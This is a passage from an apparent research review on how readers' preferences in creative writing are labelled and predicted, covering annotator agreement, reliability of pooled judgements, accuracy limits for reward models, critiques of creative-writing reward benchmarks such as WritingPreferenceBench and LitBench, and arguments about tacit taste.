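By majority vote, the experts thought the human passage better written in 82.7% of 150 pairs, while the lay readers did so in 44.0%. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups then favoured the AI passages, the experts in 62% of 90 pairs and the lay readers in 69%.

Agreement within the groups differed just as much. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the first set of pairs and 0.67 for the second. The lay readers' kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.22.

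*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used the same writing task with 28 experts and 516 lay readers. The experts and passages appear to be the same as in the other study, so this is not an independent replication, but here at least 19 lay readers judged each pair. When the AI had been prompted without fine-tuning, the lay readers' kappa on writing quality was only 0.08, but they still favoured the AI passages by a small, statistically significant margin. Readers who agree only weakly can still share a slight preference, which becomes detectable when enough of them choose. The paper also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

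The two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote more (126 words on average, against 79) and discussed the narrator's perspective, particular images and whether the tone felt earned. They penalised clichés and over-explanation. The experts' agreement can't come only from spotting the habits of AI prose, because they agreed more about the fine-tuned passages, and a leading AI detector flagged only 3% of those.

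The experts may have agreed partly because they had similar training and were of similar ages, and perhaps because they were paid $75 for every ten pairs. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right and the lay readers wrong. Choosing annotators for a reward model therefore also means choosing an audience. A model trained on the lay readers' labels would have learned to favour the prompted AI passages, while one trained on the experts' labels would have learned the opposite. If this dependence on the annotators is a fault, it comes from the data rather than from the pairwise format or the single score.

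*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fits a separate model to each reader's judgements in five collections of human and AI stories, then groups readers by the textual features that best predict their choices.

### Differences between individual readers

Lay readers also disagree with each other when no AI text is involved. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each choose one extract from each of 100 pairs. The extracts were 150 words long and came from novels, poems and online stories. Three readers judged each of the 2,000 pairs, 1,400 of which contained only human writing. Average kappa was 0.14, and it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.38 across the 20 groups of three.

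The researchers used a language model to describe each extract by 13 qualities and estimated which qualities each reader favoured. Most readers had mild tastes that differed from one another, while a few had strong ones, including one with an exceptional liking for dialogue. As a group, the readers favoured suspense and vivid sensory detail and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. When choosing between human and AI writing, only six of the 60 readers chose the human writing more often.

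*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked seven readers to compare 60 pairs of stories and explain their choices. Their explanations suggest that they noticed the same features but weighed them differently, with some valuing clear narrative over emotional immediacy.

If tastes differ this much, a reward model trained for one person should predict that person's choices better than a pooled model predicts the group's. Chung and colleagues report this result. They trained a separate model on 90 of each reader's choices and tested it on the remaining ten, rotating the test pairs. These personal models averaged 75.8% accuracy. The same kind of model reached 67.7% when trained and tested on the majority verdicts of three readers. A general language model matched that lower score without any training on the data.

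The personal models' 75.8% accuracy is almost certainly too high. Each model made ten passes through its training data, and the researchers kept the best result on its ten test pairs. If ten people guessed at random on ten pairs, the best score would average 74%. Successive passes of one model are much more alike than ten separate guessers, so the inflation is smaller than this comparison suggests. It still affects the personal models more than the pooled ones, which were tested on about 200 pairs at a time. Simpler personal models, fitted by logistic regression without this selection, reached about 62%. The study clearly shows that readers disagree, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model can learn one reader's taste from 90 choices.

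### Reliable judgement without written criteria

Fields such as literature routinely rely on people's judgement, even though low agreement between individuals might seem to make it an undependable measure of quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) defines a creative domain as one in which value is decided by experts such as editors and juries rather than by criteria fixed in advance.

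In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned this practice into a research method called the consensual assessment technique. People with experience in a field rate a set of poems, stories or collages for creativity. Each judge works alone, sees the works in a different random order, and rates them relative to one another instead of against an ideal. The researcher does not define creativity or train the judges to agree. Reliability, the expected correlation between the panel's average ratings and those of a similar panel, is typically 0.7 to 0.9.

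A panel can be this reliable even though its members agree only moderately. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average rating from the number of judges and the correlation between their ratings. With ten judges, the reliability is 0.9 if their ratings correlate at 0.47, and 0.71 if they correlate at only 0.2. Averaging largely cancels out what one judge likes or overlooks, but keeps whatever the judges have in common.

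Comparative judgement applies the same principle to school essays and other student work. Assessors look at two pieces at a time and pick the better one, usually without a detailed marking scheme, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the pooled choices into a scale. *A Meta-analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (San Verhavert and colleagues, 2019) examined 49 such assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. For 100 essays, 14 comparisons each comes to 700 judgements, because each judgement covers two essays.

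Comparative judgement can measure writing reliably using the same kind of label and the same formula as RLHF. However, preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per response, and a reward model must also score texts that nobody has judged.

High reliability means only that a second panel of similar people would produce much the same ranking. Teachers marking essays share a purpose and an idea of competent work, but readers choosing a story for pleasure may not. A large enough panel of the *LiteraryTaste* readers would also produce a reliable average, but many of them would still disagree with it.

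### Whether people know their reasons

Amabile's judges do not have to explain their ratings, and there is some evidence that explaining would change them. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, some students analysed their reasons for preferring certain college courses and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

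Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people choose reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit. Expert opinion is a debatable standard for judging people's preferences in jam, but the experiments show that giving reasons can change a preference. In the studies of expert and lay readers, every judge had to justify each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for these explanations because earlier work had found that explanations make labels more reliable, and because they expose careless participants. Neither study included a group that chose without explaining, so it is unclear whether the requirement changed anyone's choices.

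People can also give sincere reasons that are wrong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and people then explained choices they had not made.

Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, to test how well people's stated priorities match what they reward in AI responses. Participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then scored answers from up to four language models to the same prompt, on a scale from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. The researchers compared responses only within a conversation, so that differences between prompts or between harsh and lenient raters would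 not distort the results.

Length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with high scores. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, after controlling for the other measured features and for which model wrote the response. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. Phrases expressing caution, which the researchers had chosen to represent safety, made practically no difference.

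Whether people rewarded what they said they valued depended on how the researchers measured it. In one method, the researchers computed a feature from the text for each quality, such as counting phrases that introduce other viewpoints to represent diversity of opinion. For each standard deviation of priority that people gave a quality, the weight they put on its feature rose by an average of 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers instead used participants' impressions of how well each language model did on each quality, the increase was 0.93 points. People who prized creativity tended to favour models that others found creative, but the researchers' measure of varied vocabulary did not capture what these people were responding to.

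More specific comments were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Participants' reasons for individual choices closely matched their own ratings of the chosen response on the same quality, but were almost unrelated to the measured features. The close match may be partly due to people trying to be consistent, because they gave both the reasons and the ratings at the same time, after the conversation had ended.

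None of this information helped much in predicting choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, and adding stated priorities did not detectably improve it. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11. Chung and colleagues surveyed their readers about reading habits and favourite genres, and also found that the answers did little to predict choices. However, PRISM participants had only about six conversations each, and these were general chat. A longer record of one person's choices in fiction might be more useful.

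### The highest accuracy a reward model could reach

Disagreement among labellers limits a reward model's held-out accuracy, but the limit can be higher than the rate at which labellers agree with each other, because the model's choice is fixed while theirs vary. Suppose that a share p of labellers would choose the more popular response in a pair. A reward model that doesn't know who is choosing does best by always picking that response, which matches a randomly chosen labeller with probability p. Two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72% means that p is about 0.83, so the model's accuracy can reach about 83%.

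The limit is lower if opinion is more evenly divided on some pairs than on others. Suppose that everyone agrees on 44% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest. Two labellers would still agree 72% of the time, but no model could exceed 72% accuracy, because half of its answers on the divided pairs would be wrong whatever it chose. In general, if two labellers agree at a rate a, the limit lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

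| Agreement between two labellers | Limit when predicting one person's label | Limit when predicting the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 57–69% | 57–77% |
| 65% | 65–77% | 65–87% |
| 72% | 72–83% | 72–92% |
| 80% | 80–89% | 80–96% |

The first row corresponds roughly to the *LiteraryTaste* readers, if their "unsure" answers are ignored. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labels from people in their training groups, which could be almost the best possible or about ten points short of it. Zhang and colleagues tested several reward models against every individual label in MultiPref. Two large public models, with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 65.1% and 63.8%, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref itself scored 66.3%. A limit on accuracy would produce similar scores like these, although the large models might have improved with training on the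 same data.

Averaging several judges raises the limit because it makes the label more predictable. When 83% of people prefer one response, a single judge will prefer the other 17% of the time, but the majority of three judges will do so only 8% of the time and the majority of five only 4%. When people are evenly split, extra judges make no difference because the majority is still equally likely to prefer either response, so the lower ends of the ranges do not rise.

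Stiennon and colleagues' data provide a rough check on which case is more realistic. Taking the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to 78% if everyone leaned equally strongly on every pair, and not at all if people were either unanimous or evenly split. Much of the disagreement about summaries therefore seems to have been noise around a shared leaning, which averaging can remove. No comparable figure is available for fiction, where more of the disagreement may be lasting differences in taste. If so, a model that is told who is choosing can exceed the pooled limit, and its limit depends on how consistently that person chooses.

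Developers can also raise measured accuracy by removing pairs on which people disagree. The public release of HelpSteer2, for example, leaves out the most contested pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting for agreement can leave only comparisons from which a model learns superficial lessons. Filtering a test set this way makes a reward model look better without improving it. Collecting more labels for each test pair costs more, but it keeps the difficult pairs and shows which of them have a majority preference for a model to predict.

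## Tests of reward models on creative writing

Reward models' reported held-out accuracies on creative writing range from below 50% to just over 80%. Most of the disagreement is between two benchmarks. Scalar reward models did barely better than guessing on WritingPreferenceBench, while other scalar models picked the preferred story 78% of the time on LitBench. The benchmarks use different texts and judges, and the models were trained on different data.

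### Near-chance accuracy on AI-written texts

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, first released in 2025, to test whether reward models recognise good writing or merely catch mistakes. It has 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, covering 51 kinds of writing in eight genres. These include fiction, poetry, scripts, meeting minutes, product manuals and advertising copy.

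Two creative writing instructors drafted short outlines for the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them, and the instructors revised the results. Twenty language models then answered each prompt five times. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear failures to follow the prompt.

Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, graded responses from 0 to 3. They gave a 3 for original work fit for publication, a 2 for competent but predictable work, a 1 for formulaic work, and a 0 for fundamentally flawed or off-topic work. The researchers accepted a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the researchers found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

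The labels therefore come from grades against a shared written standard rather than direct comparisons. The annotators also trained for eight hours, discussing examples they disagreed on. This should make the labels more consistent, but the researchers don't report how often annotators agreed, so the highest accuracy a model could reach is unknown.

| Type of model | English | Chinese | Mean of all scores |
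|---|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% | 52.7% |
| Three generative reward models | 56.8–81.8% | 50.3–73.3% | 64.6% |
| Fourteen zero-shot judges | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% | 53.9% |

Ying and colleagues contrast scalar models' 52.7% accuracy with the 95% that reward models reach on the objective parts of RewardBench, a general test, and conclude that current methods mainly learn to detect objective errors. In their abstract, they report 81.8% accuracy for generative reward models that reason before choosing, and suggest that modelling taste may require such reasoning.

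### What the tables support

The 81.8% is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. All three generative models belong to the RM-R1 family, and their six scores average 64.6%. That average is 12 points above the scalar models' average, while the 81.8% score is 29 points above it.

Even the 81.8% is doubtful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists the same model at 59.8% on the English pairs. That figure apparently comes from a fresh run, because the paper repeats the original scores for zero-shot judges but gives new ones for RM-R1 models. A second RM-R1 model has similar scores in the two papers, 57.4% and 56.8%. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues still describe 62.5% as the top bilingual result, which contradicts their table. Almost all the other scores on English scripts imply that there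 were 23 pairs, but the 85.9% listed for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 23.

The order of the responses may have affected the generative models. Unlike a scalar model, they read both responses together and can favour the first or the second because of its position. Ying and colleagues don't report swapping the order. In the later paper's tests, reversing it changed the accuracy of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B by up to 11.9 points on an instruction-following benchmark, which is about half the gap between 81.8% and 59.8%.

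The scalar results also have problems. One of the four models, AceMath-7B, was designed for mathematics, yet its English scores match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general reward model almost four times its size, in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth, the scores differ by one point, but the two averages are identical. At least one of these rows is probably a copying error. The two rows are also the only scalar results below 50%, and one of them supports the claim that larger models do no better.

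Leaving out both rows and AceMath's Chinese score raises the scalar average to 54.9%. Using 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B in English and leaving out its unconfirmed Chinese score lowers the generative average to 58.4%. The difference is then about 3.5 points. The scalar RM-Mistral-7B beat the generative RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, which is the same size, in both languages. It also matched the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model in English.

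Averaging also hides models that did much better than chance. With 1,200 pairs, the standard error for random guessing is 1.4 points, so RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% is almost nine standard errors above 50%. Two zero-shot judges, Doubao-1.5-Pro (68.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.7%), scored even higher in English.

Scores vary between genres partly because the samples are small. The range that Ying and colleagues emphasise, from 18.2% to 81.8%, comes from two models' scores on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs, although the paper states a minimum of 20. The two models therefore got 2 and 9 pairs right. If a model guessed, the standard deviation of its scores across genres of these sizes would be roughly 6 or 7 points in English and 9 or 10 in Chinese. The scalar models' actual standard deviations averaged 10.6 and 10.0, so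 chance could explain nearly all of the variation in Chinese but not in English.

On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and three of them got only 4 of the 23 pairs right. The exception, RM-Mistral-7B, got 18 right. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the low scores in this genre, so the judges with those scores must share some preference that the annotators did not have.

The filtering did not remove every objective difference either. Preferred English responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. A model could probably beat chance just by favouring longer texts. Under the grading guide, annotators also had to give a 1 to responses in the wrong language or with a subheading on every paragraph. Rejected Chinese responses had an average score of 1.1, so some may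 have lost for faults that have little to do with taste.

Despite these flaws, the benchmark shows that reward models that score high on general tests can judge writing poorly. Later tests support this finding, but they do not support the advantage of generative models. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, a scalar model scored 67.7% on writing and a generative verifier scored 62.4%. The paper suggests this is because long texts vary more in formatting and phrasing, which may distract models that write out their comparisons.

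Newer zero-shot judges are not clearly better either. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 263 WritingPreferenceBench pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. Giving the judges written criteria clearly helped only GPT-5.2, which rose to 57.2%.

### Learning from Reddit votes

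*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used existing reader votes from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, where users post story ideas, others reply with stories, and readers vote for those they like. The researchers kept stories that had at least ten votes and were between 50 words and 2,048 tokens long, then paired stories whose vote totals differed by at least 25%.

The researchers also controlled for timing and length. Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the story with more votes had appeared later. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the winner was the longer story, so they removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer at every size of length difference.

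This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later stories, which average 550 words. The controls appear to matter more than the amount of data. When the researchers trained a small model on two much larger but less filtered sets, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, its accuracy levelled off at 65% without the timing control and 70% without the length control. However, the test pairs had passed through the same controls as the main training set, which favoured models trained on that set.

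Fein and colleagues trained scalar models with the Bradley-Terry loss, and generative models that output only "A" or "B". The best model of each kind reached about 78% accuracy. Later papers report several more results on the same test.

| Model | How it learned or judged | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Trained mainly on LitBench, writes criteria first | 80.7% |
| Llama-8B | Scalar, trained on LitBench | 78% |
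| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Zero-shot judge | 73.1% |
| Generative model with written reasoning | Trained on LitBench | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot judge | 70.2% |
| UltraRM-13B | Scalar, off the shelf | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Generative, trained on a broad mixture | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zero-shot judge | 58.1% |

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the top result. Its caption describes the figures as agreement with proprietary judges, but the baselines are identical to Fein and colleagues' results for human votes, so the caption is probably wrong. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) supplies the figures for UltraRM and Gemma. Its Gemma model scored 67.0% before training on 60,000 pairs, which came from several sources, including LitBench, and also covered code, mathematics, safety and general assistance. The zero-shot judges in the table date from 2024 and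 early 2025, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs of stories to see what Reddit's readers reward. Winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or surprising humour, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing. A simple model fitted to 32 automatically extracted features of the stories predicted 61.2% of held-out choices. Witty dialogue and characters' inner thoughts raised a story's predicted chance of winning, and long passages of world-building lowered it. Readers seem to have responded to real features of the writing, though these preferences may be particular to one forum.

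Votes are a noisy measure even of that taste. A reader can vote for one story without having read the other, and an author's reputation may attract votes. The 2025 preprint of *LitBench* adds that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

The researchers tested whether what the model had learned generalized to new readers and new texts. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The scalar model ranked them, and 46 crowd workers compared its highest- and lowest-ranked stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. In the 2026 version, they chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The preprint reported the result as 57% against 41%, and said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on the same stories.

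This margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories, and it rests on only 40 prompts. The readers may also have disagreed with one another. If they agreed as rarely as the *LiteraryTaste* readers, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one reader's choice would be between 57% and 69%. Fein and colleagues' figure could therefore mean that the model generalises poorly or that the readers had few shared preferences to predict.

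### Expert judgements and AI prose

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 labelled pairs. Experts labelled four of the datasets, and ordinary users labelled the fifth, LM Arena. The researchers trained their own reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited, treating the edited version as better. They also trained it on the quality scores, from 1 to 10, that the experts gave each version.

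The table compares this model with the off-the-shelf scalar model Skywork-8B and the zero-shot judge o3. The last column shows how Fein and colleagues' best LitBench-trained model did on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Texts compared | Trained on edits | Skywork-8B | o3 | Trained on LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | AI and human | 99.8% | 90.3% | 67.7% | 50.2% |
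| Art or Artifice | 144 | AI with AI or human | 80.6% | 68.1% | 85.4% | 47.2% |
| LAMP-test | 1,206 | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 54.2% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | 300 | Two human texts | 67.3% | 34.0% | 67.5% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Two AI texts | 51.0% | 55.8% | 59.6% | 53.8% |
| Unweighted mean | | | 74.3% | 60.5% | 64.3% | 53.1% |

The overall figures depend heavily on Synthetic Mirror. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, gets every pair in it right, so a model can do well there by recognising AI prose without judging quality. Without this dataset, the edit-trained model averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Skywork-8B 53.0%. The mean also gives the 144 pairs of Art or Artifice as much weight as the 1,959 pairs of LM Arena.

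Zero-shot judges can have the opposite problem. GPT-4o chose the preferred text in only 7.5% of Synthetic Mirror pairs, so it almost always favoured the AI's writing. Showing it five examples raised the figure to 39.5%, and further examples did not help.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared types of training label. The same small language model reached a mean accuracy of 67.7% when trained on pairs alone, 73.4% when trained on quality scores, and 74.3% when trained on both. This suggests that scores can add information the pairs lack, but most of the improvement from adding them came from Art or Artifice, the smallest dataset.

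Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each of 100 new drafts: the original, a randomly chosen edit, and the model's highest-scoring of 20 versions. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. The model agreed with the experts' preferences 66% of the time. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

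Li and colleagues have since raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on LM Arena, the largest dataset, from 59.6% to 65.2% with a method that learns from human critiques. The "WQ" column in their results covers only LM Arena, so its figures aren't comparable with the 74.3% for the whole benchmark.

### Training data, labels and texts

The scalar models that succeeded on LitBench used pairwise labels and produced single scores, but so did those that did badly on WritingPreferenceBench. Neither feature can therefore explain the failure by itself. Three differences between the tests remain as possible explanations: what the models learned from, who supplied the labels and who wrote the texts.

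Training data is the explanation with the most direct support, because researchers have varied it while keeping the test the same. Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters and raised its LitBench score from 47.7% to 72.8%. None of the scalar models tested on WritingPreferenceBench had comparable training on its annotators' judgements. Ying and colleagues therefore measured how well general reward models transfer to writing, while Fein and colleagues measured how well a reward model can learn one community's preferences from a large sample.

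Training a reward model on stories does not teach it to judge writing in general. The model trained on LitBench, which uses Reddit votes, was close to chance on four of the five Writing Quality datasets. On LAMP-test it got 47.8% of pairs right, while the model trained on edits got 72.6%, so the experts' preferences there were predictable but the LitBench model had not learned them. The edit-trained model got only 51.0% right on ordinary users' choices in LM Arena.

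The source of the labels also affects how predictable they are. Reddit scores combine many readers' votes, and Fein and colleagues discarded close contests, so the winners should be easier to predict. WritingPreferenceBench uses up to three trained annotators for each response, which should also help, though less. Every model scores fairly low on LM Arena, which fits this explanation because its labels come from a broad and less consistent group of users.

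The third difference is that people wrote all the stories in LitBench, while language models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench. The LitBench-trained model did well on only one Writing Quality dataset, Style Mimic, the only one in which people wrote both texts. It was also much worse at predicting crowd workers' preferences between AI stories than Reddit users' preferences between human ones. A model trained to compare human stories may not detect the differences that matter between two AI ones. Readers may also agree less with one another about two AI responses, just as Stiennon and colleagues agreed less about summaries from the same trained policy.

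None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the text source. Style Mimic differs from the other datasets in both its task and its writers, and the crowd study changed both the readers and the writers. UltraRM-13B scored 69.8% on LitBench, higher than any scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench, so LitBench may be an easier test even for an off-the-shelf model. But Ying and colleagues did not test UltraRM. It would help to run the LitBench-trained models on WritingPreferenceBench, and to train a scalar model on annotators' grades of AI texts and test it on other AI texts.

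Mismatched training data is most likely the main cause of the near-chance scores, with noisier labels and unfamiliar texts contributing. However, high accuracy on LitBench doesn't show that a single score is enough when readers disagree. A vote total already combines all readers' votes, so a model can predict it without representing any minority's taste.

### Whether reasoning before a verdict helps

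WritingPreferenceBench can't settle whether reasoning improves accuracy, because its generative and scalar models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. The results for its zero-shot judges are some evidence against a benefit. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (0.08). In English, Claude 4 Opus with thinking enabled scored 61.0%, while o3 at high effort scored 48.1%, well below Doubao-1.5-Pro without explicit reasoning.

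Chen and colleagues made a better comparison by switching reasoning on and off in one model, Qwen3-32B. It scored 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it. With only 263 pairs, a difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance.

Training a model to explain its verdicts has had larger effects, both good and bad. Fein and colleagues trained generative models on LitBench to give either a verdict alone or an explanation followed by a verdict, with GPT-4.1's explanations as examples. Explaining lowered accuracy from about 78% to 72%, although larger models narrowed the gap and reached 74%. The use of GPT-4.1 may have been part of the problem, since it scored only 70.2% as a judge and a model that learned to imitate its reasoning may also have learned its preferences.

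Chakrabarty and colleagues found the reverse with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model averaged 57.6% on the Writing Quality Benchmark when trained on edited pairs alone, and 67.3% when it also had to write an explanation. Most of that gain came from the Art or Artifice and Synthetic Mirror datasets, and the gain on each of the other datasets was 3 points or less. The model did best, at 70.2%, when the researchers supplied explanations with the training examples but did not require it to write any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these explanations, following examples from two professional writers.

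The amount of training data could explain why these results differ. With 1,000 edited paragraphs, an explanation gives the model information that the labels alone don't supply. With almost 44,000 pairs, a model can learn directly from the labels which stories people prefer, even when the reasons are hard to put into words, and a plausible explanation may mislead it. Wilson and Schooler suggested something similar about the students whose judgements of jam got worse when they gave reasons. Neither reward model study compared training with and without explanations at different amounts of data, so this is a guess.

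What a judge writes before its verdict may also matter. Wei and colleagues' judge first lists criteria suited to the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then chooses. It has the highest score on LitBench, 80.7%, though it was trained on much the same pairs as Fein and colleagues' models. But it started from a newer language model, and Wei and colleagues did not train a version that skips the criteria, so the improvement of about 3 points may have nothing to do with the criteria.

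## How much of a preference can be written down

Wei and colleagues' judge writes its own criteria before it chooses, while a rubric fixes them in advance. Both depend on how much of people's taste anyone can put into words. Two philosophers and a sociologist give different reasons to expect that words will miss some of it, and a recent study tries to measure how much.

### Why criteria might fall short

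Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) distinguishes two kinds of remark about works of art. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can tell that a painting is mostly pale blue or that a novel has many characters. It takes taste to tell that the painting is delicate or that the characters never come to life. By taste, Sibley meant the ability to notice such qualities, not a liking for them. Delicacy depends on plain features such as pale colours and curving lines, but Sibley argued that no description of these features, however full, can guarantee that something is delicate.

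Sibley's argument compares delicacy with concepts that plain features can establish. Four equal sides and four right angles make any figure a square. Intelligence has no such definition, but playing chess well can only count in its favour, and a person with enough abilities of this kind is undeniably intelligent. Plain features never add up to delicacy in this way. Pale colours and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid ones. A regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. Such qualities depend on the exact combination of features, and a slight change can destroy them. Sibley conceded that a plain description can rule a quality out, since a painting made up only of pale bars can't be garish, and that in rare cases it might establish one, as with a sufficiently gruesome description of an ugly face.

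Sibley also imagined someone without taste who works out rules by shrewd observation and often says the right thing. Sibley thought this person was only guessing and had no idea what delicacy is. But a reward model only has to be right often enough, so Sibley's argument doesn't limit how accurately plain features can predict people's choices. Nor does it rule out a rubric that asks whether the prose is delicate, because the judge still has to use taste to answer.

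Michael Polanyi (1966) observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that people can recognise a face among a million without being able to tell how. Polanyi's explanation is that we attend to the whole face and use its features only as clues. A 1962 paper by Polanyi had concluded that when we know something only by relying on it to attend to something else, we are uncertain or ignorant of it. Even when a rule can be stated, stating it may not help. To correct a lean, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean, but nobody learns to ride by memorising this.

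Polanyi cited as evidence an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. If literary taste works similarly, readers' choices contain information that their explanations lack, and a model trained on the choices could learn it.

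The philosopher Tim Thornton objects in *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020) that people may be fully aware of what they can't describe. Someone might recognise their raincoat by the way its sleeve meets its shoulder, and be able to point this out, but lack a tailor's vocabulary to describe it. Another standard example of tacit knowledge is sorting day-old chicks by sex, which trainees could do with 95% accuracy after four to six weeks. Thornton notes that the underlying theory was simple and that learners often used diagrams until they no longer needed them. On this view, a rubric with marked examples might convey what a list of criteria alone cannot.

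The sociologist Harry Collins attributes some tacit knowledge to groups. In 1985, he used the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which continues "10, 12, 14" in a mathematics lesson and "who do we appreciate?" in a cheer. A rule for choosing between them would itself need interpreting, so Collins concluded that people know how to continue because they belong to a community. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he describes norms that a group holds jointly, that change too often to be written down, and that people learn by taking part. Alexander Spangher and colleagues discuss this idea in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, citing food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. The inspectors disagreed less after reviewing one another's work, but adding rules did not help.

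Thornton objects to the 1985 argument's assumption that every explanation leaves a gap for something invisible to fill. A rule can be completely explicit to people who share a practice, just as a signpost is to anyone who can read one. If so, whether a criterion such as "the rhythm holds" is clear depends on who applies it.

### Three models of the same choices

Spangher and colleagues tested written criteria on how well they predict choices people had already made, such as votes, acceptances and prizes. Their dataset covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements in seven fields: fiction, humour, journalism, academia, law, mathematics and coding. It contains 42 tasks, such as predicting whether a story will get many upvotes or whether a conference will accept a paper. The main comparisons use the 28 tasks for which the researchers had trained all the necessary models.

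They built three kinds of model for each task. The program model uses only measurements that code can make, such as a text's length or whether software passes its tests. The criteria model adds written criteria. A language model scores each text on every criterion, and another model learns to combine these scores with the program measurements. The full model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. The researchers trained it with and without the criterion scores as extra input and reported the better result.

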